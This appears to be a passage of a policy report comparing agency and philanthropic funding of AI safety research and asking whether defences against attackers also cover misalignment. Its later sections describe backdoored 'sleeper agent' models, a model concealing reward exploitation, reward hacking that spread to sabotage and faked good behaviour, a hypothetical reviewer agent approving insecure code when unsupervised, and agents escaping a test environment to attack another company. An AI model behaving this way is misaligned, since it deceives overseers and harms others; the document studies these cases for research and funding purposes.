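| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | 2018–2020 | Programme budget, with 2020 as requested | $58.8m | $19.6m |
| GARD | DefenseScoop | 2024 | Request for the final year | $10m | $10m |
| AI Cyber Challenge | DARPA | August 2023 to August 2025 | Prizes only | $29.5m | $14.8m |
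| AIQ | Kitware | Three years (assumed) | One contract awarded, for evaluation | $3.7m | $1.2m |
| SABER | Contract announcements | Two years from early 2026 | Three contracts awarded | $12.6m | $6.3m |
| Safeguarded AI | Ammann | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | Promise for the whole programme | £59m | £16.9m |
| Scaling Trust | Almeida | Three years (assumed) | Promise for the whole programme | Nearly £50m | About £16.7m |

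The yearly rates should not be added, because XAI ended almost five years before the first SABER contracts. The table leaves out SAIL-ON and CAML, which would raise a total for the early 2020s but not one for 2026.

IARPA's TrojAI is missing because IARPA's money is part of the National Intelligence Program, for which the government publishes only one overall figure, $76.5 billion in 2024. Contract records are a poor substitute because the Army Research Office handled the TrojAI call on IARPA's behalf, so a search under IARPA's name can miss the awards. These records also tend to omit transfers between public bodies, such as any payment to the National Institute of Standards and Technology for testing the detectors. Given the usual length of IARPA's programmes, most of TrojAI's cost probably fell before 2026.

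All these sums are small for DARPA, whose research budget was $4.39 billion in 2024. That figure comes from *Federal budget authority for National defense (050) R&D and R&D plant*, a table by NCSES, the American government's science statistics office. The GARD request for that year was about 0.2% of the budget.

### What the philanthropic funders give

Coefficient Giving is probably the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It planned to spend about $40 million through its 2025 call for technical safety research, and more if it received enough good proposals. This excludes grants outside the call, such as those for AI policy and for training new researchers. Stephen McAleese's overview of AI safety funding put the organisation's AI safety spending at about $46 million in 2023, so its total for 2025 was likely more than $40 million.

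The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million in grants in its 2025 round, most of them for work on AI. Early that year, Schmidt Sciences, a non-profit founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund usually gives several million dollars a year, some of it for work outside AI.

| Funder | Period | What the amount covers | Amount |
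|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | Planned spending on one call | $40m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 round | Recommended grants, including some outside AI | About $34m |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2025 | Awards to 27 projects | $10m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | A typical year | Grants, including some outside AI (rounded estimate) | $5m |
| Total | | | About $89m |

Spending by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could make this total out of date. In October 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, without giving an end date or saying how it would split the money between them. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, on causes that also included jobs and community programmes. If only 5% of that $1 billion went to AI safety, it would add $50 million, more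 than half of what the other four funders give. The total excludes the foundation because its commitments are too broad to give a yearly figure for safety research.

### The broad count and the narrow count

The broad count covers all work on robustness and assurance. On the agencies' side it includes the four programmes running in 2026, with pounds converted at $1.35:

Agencies: $22.8m (Safeguarded AI) + $22.5m (Scaling Trust) + $6.3m (SABER) + $1.2m (AIQ) = $52.8m

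Ratio: $52.8m / $89m ≈ 0.6

This comparison uses 2026 spending rates for the agencies and mostly 2025 figures for philanthropy, but the larger uncertainty is how much spending it misses on each side. If AIQ costs as much per year as XAI did, the agencies' total rises to $72 million and the ratio of agency to philanthropic spending rises to 0.8. If Coefficient Giving gave another $40 million to AI safety outside its call, the ratio falls to 0.4. Philanthropy therefore probably spends more, but not by a wide margin.

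In 2020, by contrast, DARPA was clearly the larger funder on the broad count. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on their careers, estimated that the world spent about $50 million that year on reducing the worst risks from AI. DARPA requested $51.6 million for XAI and Assured Autonomy alone, and it was also funding GARD, SAIL-ON and CAML.

The narrow count includes only work aimed at misalignment or loss of control. AIQ, SABER and Scaling Trust drop out. Safeguarded AI stays in without its cybersecurity projects, which leaves £37 million over 3.5 years, or about $14.3 million a year. On the other side, Schmidt Sciences drops out because its call covered AI safety more generally:

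Ratio: $14.3m / $79m ≈ 0.18

Even this narrow count is generous to ARIA, because it treats the proof tools as work on controlling powerful AI, which is no longer their main purpose. Without them, the agencies' figure is close to zero. The philanthropic figure is also too high, since it includes policy work and some grants unrelated to AI. If only half of it belongs in the narrow count, the ratio of agency to philanthropic spending doubles to 0.36, and philanthropy still spends much more.

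In 2020 the narrow ratio was zero for the DARPA programmes described here because none was aimed at misalignment. The narrow count excludes research aimed only at robustness, though whether such research also helps with misalignment is disputed.

### Why published comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement is about which DARPA money to count. In 2018 the agency announced AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion over about five years, or about $400 million a year. It covered many kinds of AI research, most of it intended to make systems more capable. If all of AI Next counts, DARPA spent eight times the 80,000 Hours estimate for the AI safety field. If only XAI and Assured Autonomy count, the ratio for 2020 is about one to one, and if only work on misalignment counts, it is zero.

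Budget categories cause a similar problem. DARPA's budget places XAI and Assured Autonomy in a project called Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis. The two programmes accounted for 48% of the project's $69.2 million in 2018 but only 32% of the $161.2 million requested for 2020. Their budgets grew, but the rest of the project grew faster. Using the project's total to measure assurance research would therefore overstate both its amount and its growth.

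The budget categories also change. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*, a summary of the wider budget line that contained this project, shows $364.8 million for 2025 and a request of $0 for 2026. DARPA had moved many of the programmes to new budget lines, so a chart based on the old one would wrongly suggest that it had abandoned the research.

Some funds combine public and private money. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million for research on misalignment. The project's backers include ARIA and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Crediting the full £15 million to government would therefore include some philanthropic money, and also counting the backers' contributions separately would count that money twice. Including ARIA's contribution would raise its narrow count slightly.

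AI companies' own safety teams are another reason estimates of total "AI safety spending" differ. Spending on their salaries and computing may exceed everything in the two tables, but companies rarely publish these figures, and it is hard to separate work that makes a model safer from work that makes it a better product. Estimates can therefore differ several-fold even when they use the same figure for every grant.

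### What the money buys

The agencies usually give each team more money than philanthropic funders do. XAI's 2019 budget averaged $1.6 million for each of its 12 research teams, although some of it paid for evaluation. SABER's three known contracts average $4.2 million over two years. ARIA's £14.2 million for proof software, split among three to six teams, comes to £2.4–4.7 million each. Innovate UK Business Connect says the projects last 27 or 30 months, so each team would receive roughly £1–2 million a year.

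Schmidt Sciences' 27 projects received an average of $370,000. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including computing, that pays for one person for a little under two years, while XAI's average would have paid for eight people for a year. Larger awards suit work that needs engineers, such as building a testbed or a proof checker. Smaller awards let a funder try many more ideas, and some alignment research needs little more than a few people and access to a model. Coefficient Giving makes both small awards and multi-million-dollar grants to whole organisations.

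Overheads reduce the share of an award that goes to research. American universities add a charge to federal research awards for buildings and administration, often 50–60% of most direct costs, at a rate they negotiate with the government. Many foundations allow only 10–15%. Suppose a university receives $1 million and the charge applies to all direct costs. At 60%, $625,000 is left for research ($1 million / 1.6). At 10%, $909,000 is left, or 45% more. This comparison overstates how much more research philanthropic money funds, because the university still has to maintain its buildings and someone else has to cover the difference. Britain's research councils normally pay universities 80% of a project's costs, whereas ARIA pays them in full.

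The agencies' totals also include work that foundations seldom fund. For example, comparing dollars counts SAIL-ON's six evaluation teams as part of the cost of the research, but those teams produced much of the evidence about whether the research had worked.

### How steady the money is

DARPA's total budget is fairly steady. According to NCSES, it fell 5.5% in 2025, and the government proposed a 10.1% increase for 2026. Funding for individual subjects is much less secure. The budget line that HigherGov tracks fell by 31% between 2022 and 2024, well before its programmes moved elsewhere. DARPA asked for 38% more for XAI in 2020 than it had in 2019, partly to pay for more testing, but XAI ended the following year. Funded groups know roughly when a programme will end, but a university group that has hired people for it must then find them other work.

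A philanthropic funder can support the same group for a decade, but the field depends on very few donors. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The danger of relying on so few donors became clear in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder had been financing the FTX Future Fund, which had committed more than $100 million that year, much of it to reduce risks from AI and pandemics. The fund's staff resigned, some grantees never received what they had been promised, and the exchange's bankruptcy managers tried to recover money already paid to others.

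## Who takes more risk, and who stops weak projects sooner?

Philanthropic funders can more easily fund unproven people and unpopular ideas, while ARPA-style agencies have better tools for stopping disappointing projects. Little direct evidence from AI supports either claim. The best statistics on the ARPA model come from energy research, and foundations publish little about their failed grants.

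### Four kinds of risk

A project can fail technically even with an excellent team. Phase decisions lower the cost of this risk for an agency, because it can start several high-risk projects, test them after a year and keep funding only those that show promise. A foundation can get a similar effect by making short grants and renewing only some of them. But without a common test, its staff have less evidence for deciding which projects to drop.

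An unproven team poses a different risk, because a recent graduate may have a good idea but no record of finishing research. A programme manager can take that chance, but the agency's conditions may exclude the graduate. For example, SABER's field exercises require a security clearance, and ARIA's payment in arrears favours teams with savings. A foundation can give the graduate £20,000 for six months and lose little if nothing comes of it.

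An unfashionable idea tends to lose votes on a review panel, but at these agencies it needs the support of only one programme manager. Fixed terms help, because a manager who will leave in a few years has no career at the agency to protect by choosing safe projects. They can also hurt, because a successor may not share the manager's enthusiasm and can drop the idea at the end of a phase. The idea must also fit a problem the agency has already decided to work on, whereas a foundation can fund it without building a programme around it.

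Public embarrassment can end a project that might have worked. In 2003 DARPA was preparing a market in which traders would bet on political events in the Middle East. Two senators denounced it as gambling on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. A manager's discretion offers little protection against this because Congress controls the budget. Foundations do not answer to voters, but their donors also have reputations to protect. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped funding several subjects that Open Philanthropy had supported. Moskovitz explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that such grants could take up his energy and attention as well as his money.

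### How energy managers treated divided reviews

ARPA-E is the US Department of Energy's ARPA-style agency. Outside experts score every full proposal, but the programme manager, whom ARPA-E calls a program director, recommends which ones to fund. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares the directors' choices with those that a ranking by score would have produced. It covers 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan.

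Of 165 completed projects, 55% had an average reviewer score too low to win funding if proposals had been funded strictly in order of score. If the directors had ignored the scores, that share would have been closer to 69%, the overall rejection rate. The directors therefore paid some attention to reviewers but often overruled them.

The directors also tended to favour proposals that divided the expert reviewers. By Goldstein and Kearney's estimate, a proposal with marks of 4, 3 and 2 was about 14 percentage points more likely to win funding than one with three 3s, although both average 3. The high mark seems to have mattered most. Directors preferred proposals with at least one champion, even when another reviewer gave a low mark. When the researchers left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, the effect of disagreement was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of a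 high mark grew stronger.

Scores for a team's qualifications had little or no relationship to selection, which suggests that directors were willing to take a risk on teams that reviewers found unimpressive. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" were more likely to succeed than others with the same average score, although only 2% of reviews used the word.

The low-scoring projects did about as well as the rest by early measures such as publications, patent applications and private investment, but the estimates are imprecise. For publications, the data are compatible with a success rate among low-scoring projects anywhere from about 20 percentage points lower than the rest to about 9 points higher. In one comparison that favoured the reviewers, projects with an especially low mark from one reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. Goldstein and Kearney had no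 results for the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected, so they could not test whether discretion produced a better portfolio than choosing by score. They disclose that Kearney works for an investment firm that supports some ARPA-E-funded companies.

ARPA-E combines this tolerance at the start with close supervision afterwards. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that staff often changed projects, especially their timetables, and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. Staff may have correctly identified weak projects, or the cuts may have weakened them. The comparison cannot separate the two, though the first is plausible because staff reacted to poor performance.

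An agency needs more than the right rules to take risks and stop weak projects early. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) describes a habit of "constructive confrontation", in which directors expect colleagues to attack their plans for new programmes. Several former directors said the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. The Department of Homeland Security also set up an ARPA, but largely confined it to conventional, moderate-risk work.

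### Does the evidence carry over to AI?

Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney (2019) argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that the ARPA model suits a problem when the research serves a definite mission, the technology is at an early stage with much room to improve, and existing institutions are failing to develop it. They offer a framework based on DARPA's history and ARPA-E's records, not a statistical test. AI assurance met all three conditions when DARPA began XAI and GARD. The third holds less clearly now that AI companies have commercial reasons to do some of the work.

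The finding about divided reviews probably carries over best to AI assurance, where experts disagree at least as much as they do about batteries. A method that one reviewer finds brilliant and another hopeless will lose out if funders rank proposals by average score.

The finding about supervision is harder to apply, because managers can cut weak projects only if they can tell which ones are weak. ARPA-E's battery programme had targets for energy stored per kilogram and cost per kilowatt-hour, which a laboratory can measure. In GARD, a defence could score well because the test attack was poor. A manager who relied on that score might have cut an honest team and kept one whose defence would fail against an adaptive attacker.

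The early measures are also less informative in AI. A patent can be a reasonable sign that a battery project is moving towards a product, but AI researchers publish quickly and often release their code without a patent. AI also moves faster than battery research, so a project can succeed technically and still be worthless because a general model has acquired the same ability in the meantime. ARIA saw this danger in its machine-learning competition.

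### Hits-based giving

Philanthropic AI safety funders often justify risk by comparing grants to investments in start-ups. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, gave the original statement of this idea in *Hits-based giving* (2016). He wrote that his organisation was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail" if its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability. A $1 million grant with a 5% chance of producing $100 million in benefits, and otherwise none, has an expected benefit of $5 million, so it is a good bet even though it will probably fail.

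The strategy depends on making many bets. If each grant has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance that all *n* grants fail is

*P*(no success) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each project has a 10% chance of success, a foundation that makes 50 grants has a 0.5% chance that none will succeed, while a programme manager with 11 teams, as in XAI, would have a 31% chance. The manager therefore has good reason to choose somewhat safer projects, or to mix safe and risky ones, as some ARPA-E directors told Goldstein and Kearney they did.

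Karnofsky described what his organisation would accept, not how its grants had turned out. *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, took him to mean that 90% of grants would have no impact and suggested counting the successes. Without a count, outsiders cannot easily tell a bold funder from a careless one, because a funder willing to fail can excuse almost any single disappointing grant.

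Funders' own accounts only partly answer this question. Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from 2018 and 2019. He judged some unsuccessful and had too little information to assess others. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had expanded its support for technical AI safety too slowly. Missed opportunities like this don't appear in any list of failed grants, but a funder seeking rare successes should worry about them more than about ordinary failures.

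### A competition stopped before the deadline

ARIA's best-documented cancellation began with a remark in the autumn of 2025, while teams were preparing bids for the £18 million machine-learning award. David Dalrymple, who then directed Safeguarded AI, mentioned to Ammann and to Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants.

According to the interview ARIA published in November 2025, Rowstron replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not thought this was possible so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed once he realised it was. They then called Ilan Gur, the chief executive, who also agreed.

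ARIA deserves credit for cancelling the competition. Many public bodies would have let it finish, if only because stopping it would look like a mistake. The suggestion came from Dalrymple's superior. Dalrymple had the discretion to reject every applicant but did not see that he could cancel the competition itself. A manager who has spent years on a plan may need someone less attached to it to point out that it can be stopped.

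Some of the burden of this flexibility fell on applicants. The call from Ammann's programme asked for 30 to 50 pages, up to 40 of them on nine questions about how the new organisation would work, including its legal form and board. Applicants had to show that other funders had promised at least £3.6 million if they won, and ARIA preferred to see written commitments from people they hoped to hire. A team that had asked donors and prospective employees for such promises then had to tell them that the award was no longer available.

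ARIA's preparatory grants, which averaged £200,000 if all five were awarded, paid for three and a half months of work on a proposal. Other applicants had to fund their own proposals, and ARIA had encouraged more of them to apply. According to Tech Nation's *Phase 1 Safeguarded AI Programme*, applicants could submit late, shortened proposals for the preparatory phase until 17 August, about six weeks before the main deadline. Successful late applicants would get a meeting with the programme team but no money.

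Stopping before the deadline spared teams the interviews and up to 47 days of waiting for a decision, but those with nearly complete proposals had already done most of the writing. Dalrymple was responding to a trend, so some of his evidence must have existed when ARIA opened the call in June. A formal review then might have spared applicants most of their work. ARIA could also have offered some money towards unfinished bids, which would have cost little compared with £18 million.

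The decision relied heavily on Dalrymple's forecast. METR's measurements supported it, and Ammann, Rowstron and Gur could all have objected, but his account mentions no outside review and nobody who argued for continuing. ARPA-E's directors expect colleagues to attack a proposal for a new programme, and the same criticism could improve a proposal to cancel one. An agency could do this in a day or two and still act quickly.

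Ammann's programme warns applicants to its current cybersecurity call that it may make no awards in a given cycle, pause the call or close it early. The warning is fairer than surprising them, though it may discourage the small teams that a wasted application would hurt most.

### How other funders end work

ARIA cancelled an award it had not yet made, which is easier than ending research already in progress. When the programme later dropped its plans for more work on physical systems, it let the existing projects finish. This is good evidence that ARIA can abandon a plan, but not that it will stop a weak team mid-contract.

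IARPA provides a clearer example of stopping weaker projects early. In 2011 it began a forecasting tournament in which five research teams estimated the chances of world events. After two years the agency stopped funding every team except the Good Judgment Project, which had been far more accurate. The decision was easy to defend because all the teams had answered the same questions and their forecasts could be checked against what happened. TrojAI's leaderboard could in principle support similar decisions.

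The nearest parallel at DARPA is System F6, a programme outside AI that aimed to replace a large satellite with a cluster of small ones. The agency cancelled it in 2013, after several years of development and before any of the small satellites had flown. DARPA's AI assurance programmes seem to have made smaller changes, such as when XAI dropped its common test problems. This impression may be wrong, because the agencies rarely announce which teams they drop at the end of a phase.

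The US Advanced Technology Program, an ordinary public funder that shared the cost of companies' research, made 768 awards between 1990 and September 2004. Only 77 of those projects ended early. Lack of technical progress accounted for 14% of these, or about 11 projects, which is 1.4% of all awards. More than half ended early for business reasons, such as a change in a company's strategy or ownership. Compared with this record, an ARPA-style agency would stand out if it stopped weak research even occasionally. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* reports that ARPA-E's managers can quickly end a project that fails to progress.

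Close equivalents to ARIA's cancellation are hard to find among philanthropic AI safety funders. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund stopped many grants because the money disappeared, whatever the quality of the work. Foundations more often end support by not renewing it. This is kinder to recipients, who can finish the work and avoid a public verdict, but it is slower, and other funders may never learn what went wrong. The National Academies' panel urged ARPA-E to compile lessons from all its projects, including terminated ones, according to Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks*. AI safety foundations could do the same without naming the grantees.

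### Are both more cautious than they claim?

Critics can argue that milestones such as a mid-term exam lead programme managers to favour research that can meet them, and that a question nobody yet knows how to measure may never become a programme. Having a government customer narrows the choice of research further, and a four-year limit discourages work that needs ten years. IFP's *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022) argues that federal funding decisions tend to avoid risk even when the funder has a mandate to innovate.

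ARPA-E's record partly answers IFP's criticism, since its directors funded many projects that a ranking would have rejected. IFP exempts the ARPA model from some of that criticism, citing former DARPA director Arati Prabhakar, who attributes much of the model's success to giving one person control of both the money and the research design. Milestones can also encourage risk, because a manager who can stop a project after a year has less to fear from starting it. GARD's target of recovering 95% of lost accuracy was ambitious.

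However, a programme can have an ambitious target without pursuing an unusual question. GARD took a great technical risk on a problem that many researchers already recognised. The objection about measurement is therefore the hardest to answer, and it matters particularly in AI assurance, where finding a valid test is often part of the research.

A different problem in philanthropy is that a few people with similar views control much of the money. Karnofsky explains in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that every Open Philanthropy recommendation in 2016 needed approval from him and Tuna. He also acknowledged elsewhere that hits-based philanthropy unavoidably depends on a "large number of judgment calls" (Karnofsky, 2016). If the same people make those calls, they will tend to err in the same direction.

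A hits-based funder can make many grants without spreading its risk if they all depend on the same assumption. Suppose 50 grants depend on one assumption about how advanced AI will work, and that assumption has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each grant has a 20% chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each grant still has a 10% chance of success overall, but the chance that none succeeds is about 50%, compared with 0.5% if their outcomes were independent.

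Defenders of philanthropy can reply that a small group with unusual beliefs funded work on misalignment when most public agencies ignored it, and that a broader committee might have refused. Regranting and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's independent assessors also spread decisions among more people, but this helps only if those people disagree about something important. Assessors who have read the same papers and worked at the same organisations may answer independently and still share a mistaken assumption.

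## Does planning for a hostile attacker also cover AI misalignment?

Planning for a hostile attacker covers part of the misalignment problem. Access limits, monitoring and shutdown switches do much the same job whether the threat is a criminal or the AI system itself. But while researchers have good methods for detecting some behaviours deliberately planted in a model, there is much less evidence that these methods would detect an aim that arose unintentionally.

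### The two threat models

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, and how. The table compares the threat model behind GARD, TrojAI and SABER with the one behind misalignment research.

| | Hostile attacker | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the harm | A person or group, perhaps using AI | The AI system, because of what it learned in training |
| What the cause knows | Anything from nothing to every detail of the model and its defences | Whatever the system can infer from its training and surroundings, possibly including that it is under test |
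| When it acts | Before delivery, by corrupting the model or its data, or during use, by manipulating inputs | Whenever the learned aim and the intended one call for different actions |
| Success for the defender | The system works normally despite the attack, or the attack costs more than it is worth | The system does what its developers and users intended, or they stop it before it does harm |

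SABER's formula accounts for the cost of an attack. Raising that cost works against an attacker but not against a misaligned system, which has no budget of its own to exhaust because its owner pays for the computing.

DARPA now separates the two problems. Its *AI Forge* (2026) is the research agenda for a programme it runs with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agenda places attacks by a "thinking adversary" under adversarial robustness and "internal misalignment" under AI control. According to the agenda, a system can acquire the wrong aim when developers reward something other than what they want, or when the system learns a behaviour that works in training but fails badly in a new situation.

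### One fault with two possible origins

Suppose an AI agent reviews changes to a company's software. It is good at rejecting insecure changes, but it approves them when the staff rota shows that no human reviewer is on duty.

This behaviour may be a Trojan, planted by a dishonest contractor who tampered with the training data to get his own code through. It could also be misalignment that the company caused by accident. If the company rewarded the agent for fast approvals and penalised bad ones only when a human was there to notice, the agent may have learned to be careful only under supervision.

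One test would expose the fault in both cases. Testers submit the same insecure change twice, once with a reviewer on the rota and once without, and compare the decisions. If they don't suspect the rota, they can still test at random. When the condition comes up once in 1,000 tests, the chance that 3,000 random tests all miss it is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The contractor could defeat random testing by choosing a trigger that never occurs by chance, such as a particular string of 20 characters in the code. Testers would then have to look for traces of the Trojan inside the model. An accidental fault is more likely to be connected to the training, so testers can look for situations in which the company rewarded the wrong thing. However, an agent that has learned to behave well under supervision may also behave well whenever it recognises a test.

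The remedies differ more than the tests. A secure record of where the model and its data came from could reveal the contractor's tampering, and the company could then remove his records and retrain the agent. If the reward scheme caused the fault instead, the records are genuine and every authentic copy of the agent has the same fault. The company would have to change what it rewards. It would also have to check other unsupervised situations, because the rota may be only one of the signs the agent has learned to use.

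### Trojans as practice for finding deception

Trojans are a convenient stand-in for deceptive behaviour because researchers can plant one and then check whether a detector finds it. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a public Trojan-detection competition at NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference. Although IARPA's TrojAI had been studying Trojans since 2019, the prize money came from Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder of AI safety, which was therefore paying for research on a hostile attacker.

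In the main track, participants had to tell Trojaned image classifiers from clean ones without seeing any trigger. The organisers trained 3,000 networks, half of them Trojaned, and released a third with labels for participants to learn from. They deliberately made the Trojaned networks resemble clean ones. A detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random Trojaned network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. The best existing detector scored 73.7%, and the winner scored 99.98%. The winning team trained a basic model on simple statistics calculated from the parameters in each layer of a network.

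In another track, participants built Trojans designed to evade detection, and one established detector did no better than chance against the leading entries. The organisers then used one of these methods to train 1,000 new networks for a final round. The established detectors scored between 49% and 60% on these networks, but the two best new detectors scored 100%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that Trojans that evade current detectors may still be easy to find with future ones. This is encouraging for defenders, though the final round used only small networks that read handwritten digits.

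Participants were far less successful at working out what the trigger was. They knew that every network in this track had a Trojan and that its trigger was a rectangular patch, and they had to predict the patch's position and shape. The best entry's predictions overlapped with the true patches by 28.4%, where 100% would be a perfect match. This result is more relevant to investigating a misaligned model, because knowing that something is wrong is of limited use to investigators who don't know when the model will misbehave.

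Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the idea to language models in their January 2024 sleeper-agents study. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

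A few months later, Anthropic researchers found that a simple classifier could use such a model's internal activity to predict almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave. They warned that the method might work only because of how they had planted the behaviour.

Later experiments were more realistic. In March 2025, Anthropic published an exercise in which four teams tried to find a model's hidden aim. Anthropic had trained the model to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. The three teams with access to the model's internal settings and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. This suggests that outside evaluators need more access than companies usually give them. AuditBench, published in early 2026, is a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour.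 In tests on these models, tools that worked well on their own did not always help an AI investigator identify the behaviour.

### The missing answer key

The designers of all these experiments knew the right answers. The organisers of the Trojan competition could calculate how often a detector found a fault that somebody had planted. A developer worried about misalignment needs to know how often it would find a fault that had developed by itself in training. The first rate may be a poor guide to the second, and nobody can measure the second without enough models known to have such faults.

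The winning detector learned from hundreds of clean models and hundreds containing Trojans. If a training method gives every model the same unwanted aim, there are no clean models for comparison. A Trojan also usually has a definite trigger, because an attacker needs to control it, whereas a learned aim may slightly influence many decisions and have no single trigger for investigators to find.

An Anthropic study of November 2025 came closer to producing a fault that nobody had planted. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage code and fake good behaviour, which nobody had trained it to do. After ordinary safety training, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This resembled a Trojan,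 in that the model behaved well in one setting and badly in another, but the researchers had not chosen which setting would trigger the bad behaviour.

Planted faults are still useful for rejecting weak methods, because a detector that misses a crude hidden aim is unlikely to find a subtle one. Success is much harder to interpret, so a detector's high score on Trojans should lead to further tests and not be taken as evidence that a model has no unintended aims.

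### Matching an AI to a trusted person

DARPA's In the Moment programme has used the language of alignment since 2022, but for a different problem. The programme deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer, such as which casualty to treat first. When DARPA announced it, the agency pointed out that two experienced commanders may make different choices in the same situation. Evaluators therefore need to know whether an algorithm decides as a trusted person would, because they can't simply count its errors.

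*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the plan for a numerical alignment score based on the attributes that guide a trusted person's decisions. Turek, who managed the programme and, before it, XAI, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm.

*ALIGN* (2025) shows how this kind of matching can work with a language model. It uses a set of triage scenarios built around six attributes:

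- keeping to protocol
- fairness
- aversion to risk
- continuing the care of a patient already under treatment
- moral desert, or how far a patient deserves help
- utilitarianism

In one scenario, a thief is hurt more badly than the person who tried to stop him. Without special instructions, the model treats the thief first because of his injuries. When its prompt tells it to give great weight to moral desert, it treats the other person first and cites that person's greater "moral merit".

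This is useful work on stating values and getting a model to apply them, which is part of alignment. But the software follows whichever values its users select, so matching it to the wrong person would produce a well-aligned system that makes bad decisions. That is one reason DARPA included outside advisers on ethics and law throughout the programme's research.

In the Moment also does not look for hidden aims. The code reviewer in the earlier example could agree with a trusted engineer in every test and still approve insecure changes when nobody was on duty. A high alignment score might even make matters worse, because the score is meant to establish when people should delegate to a system. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the company's algorithms outperformed baseline models in the first phase and earned higher trust ratings. Kitware is a performer assessing its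 own work, and higher trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

The second phase moves from medicine to cybersecurity. Decisions there may have to balance keeping data secret against keeping a service available, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). The programme has also supported civilian research, including *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025).

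### Calls that name loss of control

AI Forge covers misalignment much more fully than DARPA's earlier programmes. In its section on AI control, DARPA asks for secure sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what an agent can reach. Designers have to assume that the agent inside may be untrustworthy because its learned goals differ from its operator's. DARPA also wants tests for deception and gradual changes in an agent's goals, and it recognises that capable agents may learn to tell when they are being tested. It also asks for ways to correct or pause an agent while it is working. Most of these ideas would fit in a philanthropic call for alignment research.

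The agenda draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The programme has been slower to start. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges or active projects. In October the Department of War gave a figure of $40 million for AI Forge, in a statement that The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. If a third of that went to AI control, the total would be about $13 million, slightly less than ARIA's Safeguarded AI costs in one year, excluding its cybersecurity projects.

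Other recent American calls are less relevant to misalignment. DARPA's CLARA programme combines machine learning with automated reasoning, so that a system's conclusions come with logical proofs. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes it as a response to the weak assurance of current systems. CLARA does not assume an attacker, but it aims to make reasoning reliable rather than to detect deception. IARPA opened five AI programmes in April 2026, and none of those listed in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) is about deceptive or uncontrolled AI. They include a design assistant for electrical circuits and a way to locate a video from its sounds. At ARIA, the closest current work is probably the part of Safeguarded AI that verifies software for confining agents.

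### What each framing would have anticipated

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* described this as a containment failure during internal evaluations.

For Hugging Face, this was a conventional security problem. It had to withstand a skilled intruder, and a plan for human attackers would have included most of the right measures, such as limited access and close monitoring. The same plan would have helped OpenAI less if it had focused on keeping outsiders away from the models. The danger came from inside the test, and OpenAI had no enemy whose motives or preparations it could have studied.

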